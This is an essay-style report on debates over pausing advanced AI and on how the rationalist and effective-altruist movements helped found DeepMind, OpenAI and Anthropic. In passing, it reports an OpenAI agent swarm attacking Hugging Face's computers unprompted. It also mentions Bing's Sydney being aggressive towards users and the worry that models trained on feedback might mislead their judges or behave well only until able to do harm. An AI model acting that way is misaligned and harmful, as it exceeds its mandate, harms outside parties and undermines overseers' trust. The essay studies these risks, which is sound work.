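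Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, which was speeding up progress across the industry. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He opposed a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. Now that researchers have models worth studying, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's view that a delay helps most when it comes late.

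But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he wants its benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training, according to Axios's report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He doesn't treat the odds of disaster as fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. In the delay model, this means that p1 depends on what people do with the T years.

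Nobody has shown, however, that care will be enough for a system smarter than its makers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger from the rationalist community, complains that Amodei asserts that care will be enough but hardly argues for it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he had already criticised Amodei's January essay, where Amodei wrote that the pessimists' theory assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz replied that the theory doesn't assume this, because power is also useful to a system with a hundred goals. He also objected that Amodei justifies racing ahead on the grounds that others will do so anyway. If every leading company reasons this way, none of them will stop.

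Yudkowsky and Soares would halt first and build much later. They want a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. MIRI would keep the halt until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed". If governments won't agree to a halt now, MIRI wants them to at least prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

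Such a halt would have to work everywhere for decades and then end at the right time. Bostrom lists many ways it could fail. Research might move to secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the halt ended. The authority needed to enforce the halt might become tyrannical, or the halt might quietly become permanent. MIRI concedes that regulators might struggle to recognise when it was safe to resume, and says its policy work is "very unlikely to save us", though it considers every other plan it knows of even less likely to succeed.

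How much these failures matter depends on how dangerous it is to build now. In the delay model, if building now carries a 90% risk, a 20-year halt is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 88%. If the risk starts at 5%, a 20-year halt is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely.

One reader replied that MIRI's statement was too pessimistic about alignment research. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was little evidence of how hard the problem was. If that is right, a halt might need to last only a few years, provided many more people worked on alignment in that time.

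Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people cleverer. They think humans at their present level of ability should not try to align a superintelligence. Enhanced humans, or human minds copied into computers, could take over the task. Soares adds that regulators could judge this kind of research more easily, because the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. Bostrom reports that the pair have suggested genetically engineering a team of exceptional geniuses.

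This would be slow, since engineered children would need decades to grow up and learn the subject. In the delay model, with a starting risk of 20% and 0.75% of living people dying each year, a 30-year wait is slightly worse than building now, even if it removes the risk completely. The plan makes sense for people who think the present danger is far greater than 20%, or who give most weight to future generations. It also works only if the halt lasts the whole period, and cleverer people might choose to build AI faster.

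Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that they come first. This would make the wait safer whatever happened to AI, and it does not require a world authority. But the same research often serves both attack and defence. An AI that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for thieves. Defences against viruses and hackers might also do little against a superintelligence that could invent a kind of attack nobody had prepared for.

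The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposes such restrictions. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Fortune (2024) quotes him as writing that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei answered that the brain and the rest of the universe are just maths too, so we can't tell whether something is dangerous from the fact that it is maths.

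Andreessen's point about lost lives is serious, and Bostrom's case for speed rests on it. But it leaves out the deaths that AI could cause. At today's death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points. To justify building as fast as possible, Andreessen would need to show that the risk is negligible or that extra time would not reduce it.

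Few people in this dispute say that nobody should ever build superintelligence, though Bill Joy's 2000 proposal came close. Someone can hold that view consistently by denying that even a successful outcome would be good. Davis cannot imagine the benefits on Amodei's list outweighing the harms, because a tool that speeds up cancer research tenfold may speed up scams, surveillance and weapons development just as much. He also fears that very rapid change, even for the better, could make people lose their grip on reality.

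A permanent ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could build a computer, and it would prevent any cures that only superintelligence could find. Bostrom makes this point by reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Opponents of his argument can reply that medicine was advancing before AI, and that narrower systems may supply many of the cures.

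### Who has agreed to the risk

All these plans leave the decision to a small number of people, whether they run companies, laboratories or governments. Haggstrom argues that imposing a risk on everyone requires their informed consent. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He notes that Bostrom's 2026 paper does not discuss consent. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar complaint about the whole attempt to build AI that can replace people, writing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) that "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance."

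Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and he argues for slowing down partly because the public needs time to deliberate. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, welcomes this concern in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but does not think the industry can restrain itself. Amodei compares the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

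Advocates of delay also face a problem of consent. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and cannot safely wait for better odds. The young and healthy could outvote them in a worldwide referendum, and the resulting halt would deprive some of them, without their consent, of a treatment that might have saved their lives. Voters could later end a halt, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction, but ending the halt would not help those who had died in the meantime.

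## How warnings about AI helped to found AI companies

Someone who fears advanced AI but still wants it may decide that careful people should build it before careless ones do. This reasoning contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rationalists and their allies also supplied ideas, introductions, money and staff. There is good evidence for most of these links. It is harder to say whether these contributions made AI arrive much sooner, because other people were working towards the same technology.

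### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, first met the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article cited in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky was then still trying to hasten the Singularity. Legg later wrote on the SL4 mailing list and on LessWrong, where in 2011 he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, quotes the remark in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. When Legg made it, he had already spent about a year building DeepMind to create AGI, with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman.

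Few investors in 2010 wanted to hear about AGI. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) describes, Hassabis recalled that the pitch confused people: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else."

Hassabis and Legg found their first investor through the Singularity Summit, where both gave talks that year. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel. Thiel, a technology investor, had helped to start the Summit and gave money to the Singularity Institute. Torres writes that Hassabis followed Thiel home after the conference to ask for support, and that Thiel offered $1.85 million.

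Jaan Tallinn came to DeepMind through Yudkowsky's essays, which he found on Overcoming Bias in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype. He told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in 2026 that he had written his own software to read them in order. In March 2009 he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at San Francisco airport. Tallinn had been a sceptic until then, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board. He said his strategy was "to displace money that doesn't care".

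DeepMind might have found other backers, but probably not right away. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. If AGI became a mainstream investment within about two years, the introduction at the Summit may have led to DeepMind starting a year or two sooner. The introduction could have mattered more if the founders would have given up while waiting for funding, or if DeepMind itself did much to make the field respectable.

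### OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog early in 2015. That year Altman also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both men clearly took the argument seriously, but the book may not have given them the idea for the company, since Musk had already invested in DeepMind and Altman was already interested in AI.

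In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) identifies the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference on AI risk as a more immediate cause. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter that came out of it, and months later they helped found OpenAI. But thousands of other people also signed the letter and almost none of them founded an AI company, so the signatures are better evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed than of why they founded it.

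*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated also influenced Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman turned towards harder technical projects, including AI, and he and Thiel discussed DeepMind's progress. Yudkowsky had therefore affected OpenAI in two ways, through his arguments and through DeepMind, which he had helped to get funded.

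Tallinn told Hsu that Hassabis had planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the time gained to make the technology safe. The plan failed after other founders who worried about AI started OpenAI, and later Anthropic and Musk's company xAI, because people and ideas moved between the companies and none could stay far ahead.

In 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit just over a year old, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to it, and Karnofsky received a seat on its board. The grant came too late to explain why OpenAI was founded, and it was small beside the $13 billion that Microsoft had put in by 2024, more than 400 times as much. The board seat gave effective altruists a say in OpenAI's decisions, and the grant signalled to others in the movement that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. Landau-Taylor adds that leaders of AI companies were speaking and recruiting at effective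 altruist conferences from 2015. He thinks a substantial share of the companies' best researchers came by such routes, though he gives no count.

Karnofsky had personal ties to OpenAI's staff. Landau-Taylor writes that Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher there, was Karnofsky's housemate, and that Amodei's sister Daniela, who also worked at the company, was Karnofsky's wife. After the Amodeis started a rival company, Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, replaced him.

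### Anthropic

The movement's part in founding Anthropic is the easiest to see. Tallinn had met Dario Amodei through MIRI. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed forward the large language models that led to ChatGPT, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Tallinn regularly met Amodei and others there and offered to fund safety research, but he put no money into OpenAI.

When Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he got in touch immediately. Semafor's sources said that Amodei and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Salon puts his share at $25 million.

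FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested a much larger sum, $500 million. Landau-Taylor calls Bankman-Fried the second-largest donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gave heavily to effective altruist projects, also invested early. Many of the first employees were effective altruists.

Tallinn had mixed feelings about investing in Anthropic. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He aimed to displace careless money, which was possible only if ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic without him. In that case, his investment did little to hasten AI, and could improve the company only if he had some influence over it. If nobody else would have funded Anthropic, he had helped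 to create another competitor.

He seems to have gained limited influence. He turned down a board seat because it would have conflicted with his work at the Future of Life Institute, and argued that Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, should have one. He told Hsu that by 2026 the board had grown and each investor had less say. He did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to do.

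Anthropic's founders had experience that would have appealed to many investors, and Google and Amazon later invested far more than Tallinn did. But Tallinn and FTX invested before ChatGPT showed how popular a language model could be, so their early money probably mattered more than its share of the later total suggests.

### Training from human feedback

The movement also helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. He defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

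Christiano thought training on human judgements was the simplest plausible way to align an AI. He expected it to run into trouble when people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions, or when a system behaved well only until it was able to do harm. Some possible remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also required a machine to learn from slow and expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought learning from such judgements was impractical. He wanted to make the simple version work so that people would study the ways it might fail.

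Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use people. Legg was a co-author of the resulting paper, so a founder of DeepMind and a future founder of Anthropic both contributed to it. An attempt that year to use the method with language models was not promising enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to work on debate between AIs later, started a larger team, which completed its first language project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some of his colleagues then began adding it to OpenAI's.

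One of the main complaints from Oliver Habryka of LessWrong was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made unsafe systems look safe, so people would take the problem less seriously. Paul Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that without it companies would hide the same faults with cruder methods. He also thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of the more serious failures, such as a model that misleads the people who judge it.

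Habryka also complained that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit for that success. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when the public didn't know how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-4.

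Habryka and Christiano partly settled their disagreement about money by comparing it with total investment in AI. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in all, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought companies would aim more of the new money directly at AGI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as other spending on AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

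Christiano estimated that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, a speedup of 0.3% amounts to about four days. He called the estimate a wild guess, and thought an effect of that size probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI.

Two comparisons help show how much RLHF itself contributed. The first is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, though one commenter found the older model unimpressive in conversation and noticed a clear improvement in ChatGPT on its first day. OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The second involves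 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was aggressive towards its users. Habryka had seen a plausible guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. Others pointed out that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

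Christiano also argued that someone else would have used the method once it became commercially important. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself worried about safety, and that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Habryka overlooked DeepMind, which had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback by September 2022. But Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so Sparrow is not independent evidence for Christiano's claim either.

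Christiano conceded that most of the research he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well until models were larger than GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited. But he wrote that critics would have a better case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models. Amodei's work at OpenAI is the clearest example.

### The case that the movement sped AI up

In January 2023, Habryka was closing an office in Berkeley that his team had run for people working on AI risk. In messages from that month, published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), he wrote that the rationalists, the effective altruists and ideas about alignment had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies. He thought they had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would come much sooner because of them. He would have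 felt better about a world without any of the companies, though he was quite uncertain.

Habryka's reasons went beyond the founding of companies. He had noticed that people who learned about the danger of AGI tended to race towards it instead of hesitating, and he thought that people worried about AGI were responsible for a very substantial share of the progress towards it. He thought an innocent explanation somewhat less likely: that the movement attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and who might have done well in AI anyway. He had spent almost ten years building up this community and had no obvious wish to condemn it, though people at the centre of a movement can easily overrate its importance.

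The following month Altman made a similar claim on Twitter. He wrote, in Torres's lightly edited version, that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind to get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman witnessed OpenAI's founding first-hand, though not DeepMind's. But he was also partly teasing one of his severest critics, as Torres says, so the remark is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky mattered compared with other factors.

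That April, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on Marginal Revolution. Cowen was impressed by the movement's influence and said the people he called "Doomsters" were, in practice, the greatest accelerationists. He argued that nobody can separate funding for AI safety from progress in AI, because few people take an interest in safety until the technology advances.

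Landau-Taylor argued in Palladium magazine in January 2025 that people who warn of a superintelligence also advertise it, because they tell ambitious engineers that it is possible and would be supremely powerful. He compares them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal-burning power stations. He also says the result was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether their publicity might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the argument and agreed that it was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits of publicity would outweigh that risk. Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments, which he thinks will respond to the warnings by developing AI for their armed forces.

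He also says that nobody has a sound way to predict when AGI will arrive, so it is hard for him to say how much the movement has changed that date. His evidence supports the more modest claim that the movement helped start companies that then made important advances.

Torres goes further, writing in Salon that without the people who warned about AI "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Torres thinks the founders went ahead because they expected someone to build AGI eventually and believed they were the right people to do it, and compares this to drilling a hole in a boat and then demanding to be captain. Torres is more cautious about DeepMind, saying only that without the Summit the company might not have started, or might have started later. If it had only started later, the race might have been delayed rather than prevented.

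### Whether it would have happened anyway

The main reply is that AI was about to advance quickly whatever the rationalists did, because the advances came from work that did not depend on LessWrong. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies soon competed to hire people who could build such systems. The chips used to train them were getting cheaper and better, at first mainly because of demand from video games. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

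Cheaper computing also limits how large the movement's effect can have been. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one person gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had brought AGI forward by more than a decade, reasoning that unless hardware stopped improving, today's methods would become cheap enough within ten years for someone else to try them. Another commenter, who was very angry about what had happened, estimated the speedup at about five years.

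But large companies do not always use what they invent. Google invented the transformer but at first chose not to scale up language models as aggressively as OpenAI did. By early 2022 it had a conversational model called LaMDA, but OpenAI showed how many people wanted one. This suggests that starting the present race took not only talent and computing power but also an early belief that very general AI was within reach. The rationalists had been spreading that belief for years.

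More generally, Christiano thinks that technology depends mostly on fundamentals such as hardware, while Habryka thinks it depends more on particular people and events. Christiano objected that giving OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the transformer as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT would bring the total to far more than there was to explain. A commenter replied that credit can correctly add up to more than 100%. If a company would not exist without both of its founders, each is responsible for the whole company in that sense, and their effects add up to 200%. Altman could therefore be right that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI, even if Musk's money and Google's research were just as critical.

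Christiano also doubted that slower progress in those years would have helped much. If companies had held back, they could have caught up quickly once they realised what was possible, making later changes more abrupt. He expected researchers to do most useful safety work once they had systems close to the dangerous kind, so a week of delay in 2018 was worth less than a week later on. This does not address Habryka's worry that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, since the extra competitors would still be racing when systems became dangerous.

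### Building AI and drawing attention to it

Wei Dai blames the early plan to build Friendly AI for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that Dai had treated two separate decisions as one. Yudkowsky tried to build Friendly AI, and he also publicised superintelligence, gave talks and introduced people to one another, but he could have done either without the other.

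Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build Friendly AI did much to hasten the race. He would be surprised if Hassabis had started DeepMind because he expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to do it first. Byrnes thought it more likely that Hassabis believed MIRI would never build anything powerful, and DeepMind's technical methods were very different from MIRI's. Byrnes agreed there was a strong case that the publicity had brought AGI closer. But it had also helped to create the field of alignment, and he thought that people whose lives are at risk should generally be told about the danger.

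The history of DeepMind supports Byrnes, but it also shows that "publicity" covers several different activities. Legg heard Yudkowsky promote AGI in 2000, before Yudkowsky had come to fear it, so a warning cannot have first drawn him in. Yudkowsky later introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, which helped them raise money. Dai could not find out why Yudkowsky did it. Tallinn invested in the companies to try to influence them from inside. The movement could have published all its warnings without making the introduction or the investments.

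OpenAI is a harder case for defenders of the movement, because the warnings seem to have helped persuade Musk and Altman to found it. Anyone who says that a technology could give its owner control of the future also gives people a reason to want it, or to keep someone they distrust from getting it first.

### What would show a large effect

Much of the dispute comes down to how much of the companies' work other people would have done anyway. Suppose companies with roots in the movement were responsible for a share s of all AI progress over T years, and that others would have replaced a fraction r of that work. Without the movement, progress would have run at 1 − s(1 − r) times its actual speed, and the same advances would have taken

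T / (1 − s(1 − r)) years.

Suppose s is 40% and T is ten years. If others would have replaced 90% of the work, the movement brought these advances forward by about five months. If they would have replaced half of it, the movement brought them forward by two and a half years, and if none of it, by nearly seven. Torres and Landau-Taylor offer evidence mainly about s, by showing how many important companies had ties to the movement, and say much less about r.

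The published guesses differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Who made the guess | Cause | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on LessWrong | The whole movement | About 5 years |

Christiano's estimate of a few days covers one person's work and leaves out the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the movement as a whole could still have had a large effect. None of these figures comes from a systematic study.

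Better evidence could come from the companies' early records. Letters from investors who turned DeepMind down in 2010, or who wanted to invest in Anthropic in 2021 and found no room, would show whether the companies needed money from Thiel and Tallinn. It also matters what the founders would have done otherwise. Amodei had worked on AI at Google before joining OpenAI, so he would probably have stayed in the field without it, but he might not have had the same freedom to build ever larger language models.

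It would also help to know what companies with no ties to the movement were doing, mainly before ChatGPT. Since its release in November 2022, every competitor has known that such a product could attract an enormous public, and a company that copied it within months might never have tried otherwise. Google's internal plans from 2020 to 2022 would be especially useful. If its managers already meant to release a chatbot in 2023, OpenAI sped things up by only a few months, but its founding made a much larger difference if they meant to keep LaMDA in the laboratory indefinitely.

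## Joining the AI companies or opposing them

People who fear advanced AI disagree about how to treat the companies that build it. Some join or invest in those companies, hoping to make the technology safer from within. Others want governments to stop the companies' most ambitious work. Both groups include rationalists and effective altruists.

### The case for working inside a company

The argument for joining runs roughly as follows:

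1. Companies will build very capable AI, perhaps soon, whether or not cautious people help them.
2. A careful company is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one.
3. Safety researchers need to study the strongest models, and training those takes a great deal of money.
4. A leading company can set an example for its rivals and help governments write good laws.
5. Cautious people should therefore found, fund or join a careful company that stays near the front.

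Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies the company's existence in much the same way. Several of its founders had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so they expected rapid progress to continue. They wrote that they might have preferred the change to take centuries, but had to prepare for what they expected.

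Anthropic's main reason for working with large models was research. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods do not work at all on small models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need to experiment on them to prove it.

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the problem was. If it was easy, existing training methods would nearly be enough, and the company's safety work would matter less. If it was difficult but soluble, research might prevent a catastrophe. If it was practically insoluble, Anthropic promised to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. If it was slightly less hopeless than that, the company might support halting AI progress while researchers worked on it. Anthropic said people should assume the worst case was possible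 until they had enough evidence against it. The essay gives a reason to stop but does not specify a measurement for deciding when.

80,000 Hours, the effective altruists' careers organisation, gives individual readers more guarded advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It recommends considering certain jobs, such as alignment research, protecting models from theft, and writing the rules for releasing them. It thinks someone in such a job can reduce the danger even if the employer increases it overall, because companies have stronger models and more computing power than outside researchers.

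80,000 Hours cites the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic published in 2023, which tied more capable models to stricter safeguards, as evidence that one company can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours also had the impression that AI companies had been instrumental in bringing about President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this kind of influence can be short-lived.

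### How joining can go wrong

The prediction that someone will build advanced AI anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because skilled, cautious people who believe it go to work for the AI companies. 80,000 Hours argues that a new employee makes a difference even if someone else would otherwise have taken the job. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce, and the person who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate. It therefore warns readers against jobs that mainly speed up progress towards very powerful AI, though it allows exceptions.

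A careful company can also make the race worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. A new company that makes a careful leader 30 percentage points more likely reduces the overall risk by 0.3 × 10, or three points. If its arrival makes every competitor hurry and that adds more than three points, founding it was a mistake. The benefit also depends on how much more careful the company is. If the risk with it in the lead were 18% instead of 10%, the same change in leadership would reduce the overall risk by only 0.6 points.

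Anthropic acknowledged this tension in 2023. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it had used the first version of Claude for safety research before releasing it publicly. Critics say its leaders also gave early staff and investors the impression that it would not push the limits of what AI could do. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' models on most standard tests.

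Competition has weakened written promises too. Anthropic's original scaling policy required it to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to do this unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. He may be right, but that is also the situation in which keeping the promise would have hurt the company most.

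In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complains that the essay hardly mentions incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from moving faster, so he thinks a company that says it will resist these pressures needs to explain how. Part of Anthropic's answer was a trust with the power to choose some of the company's directors, whose members own no shares in the company. The trust limits what investors can demand, but employees still have an interest in the share price.

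According to 80,000 Hours, AI companies often pay partly in shares and reward people for staying, which some employees experience as "golden handcuffs". Colleagues may also gradually persuade a worried newcomer to worry less. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or disclose that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) circulated a revised version of the advice that August and said that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these jobs.

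### The campaign for a halt

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public communication and policy in 2023, when it no longer expected research to succeed in time. It thought the case for halting AI development might attract more donors than its technical research had, because it was much easier to explain, but it did not know whether its research donors would fund a campaign. It expected to spend about $5.6 million in 2024.

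Yudkowsky had made the case for a ban in TIME in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was too little and did not sign. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track every advanced chip sold, and he thought they might need to use force, including air strikes on illegal data centres. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not inviting individuals to attack anyone, though some readers took this as a call for violence.

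*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, made the same argument to a general audience. A month after it appeared, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises demonstrations and helps volunteers lobby politicians for a treaty.

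Many of these campaigners think that safety researchers who join the companies make matters worse. They argue that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher will hardly change this, since the companies spend far more on making models capable than on controlling them. Nobody knows at what level of ability a model becomes impossible to control, so building each more capable model is a gamble. Having respected safety researchers on staff may also make the gamble look more responsible than it is.

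A ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could start with chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But the number of chips needed for a given result falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about ten chips in ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest a limit as low as eight of 2024's best chips, and would also ban publishing research into more efficient methods. Rules that strict might work for longer, but they would also cover universities and small businesses, and enforcing them would require far more surveillance.

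Rival states pose a related problem, because each government might prefer a worldwide halt over a race, yet still carry on if it suspected others of cheating. Supporters of a treaty compare it to nuclear arms control, where governments agreed to limits because each side could check on the other. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they would find it harder to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or doing ordinary business.

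The campaign also needs lasting public support. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2025 statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never exist. But agreeing with a pollster does not show that people would vote on the issue or accept slower medical progress. Opinion can also shift quickly. In May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* said that catastrophe looked "increasingly far-fetched" as people became used to the limits of the chatbots of the time. By late 2026, staff at the leading companies were discussing whether their newest models were too dangerous to release.

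### Safety staff at OpenAI

The hardest test of influence from within came at OpenAI, where several board members cared about the dangers of AGI. In November 2023 the board fired Altman as chief executive, but most of the staff wanted him back. The board had the formal power to remove him but could not keep him out without the employees' support. He returned within days, and three safety-minded directors then lost their seats.

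Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then changed sides, left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a team on controlling superintelligence with him, left the same week. OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

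In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies not to punish staff who went public about risks after other channels had failed.

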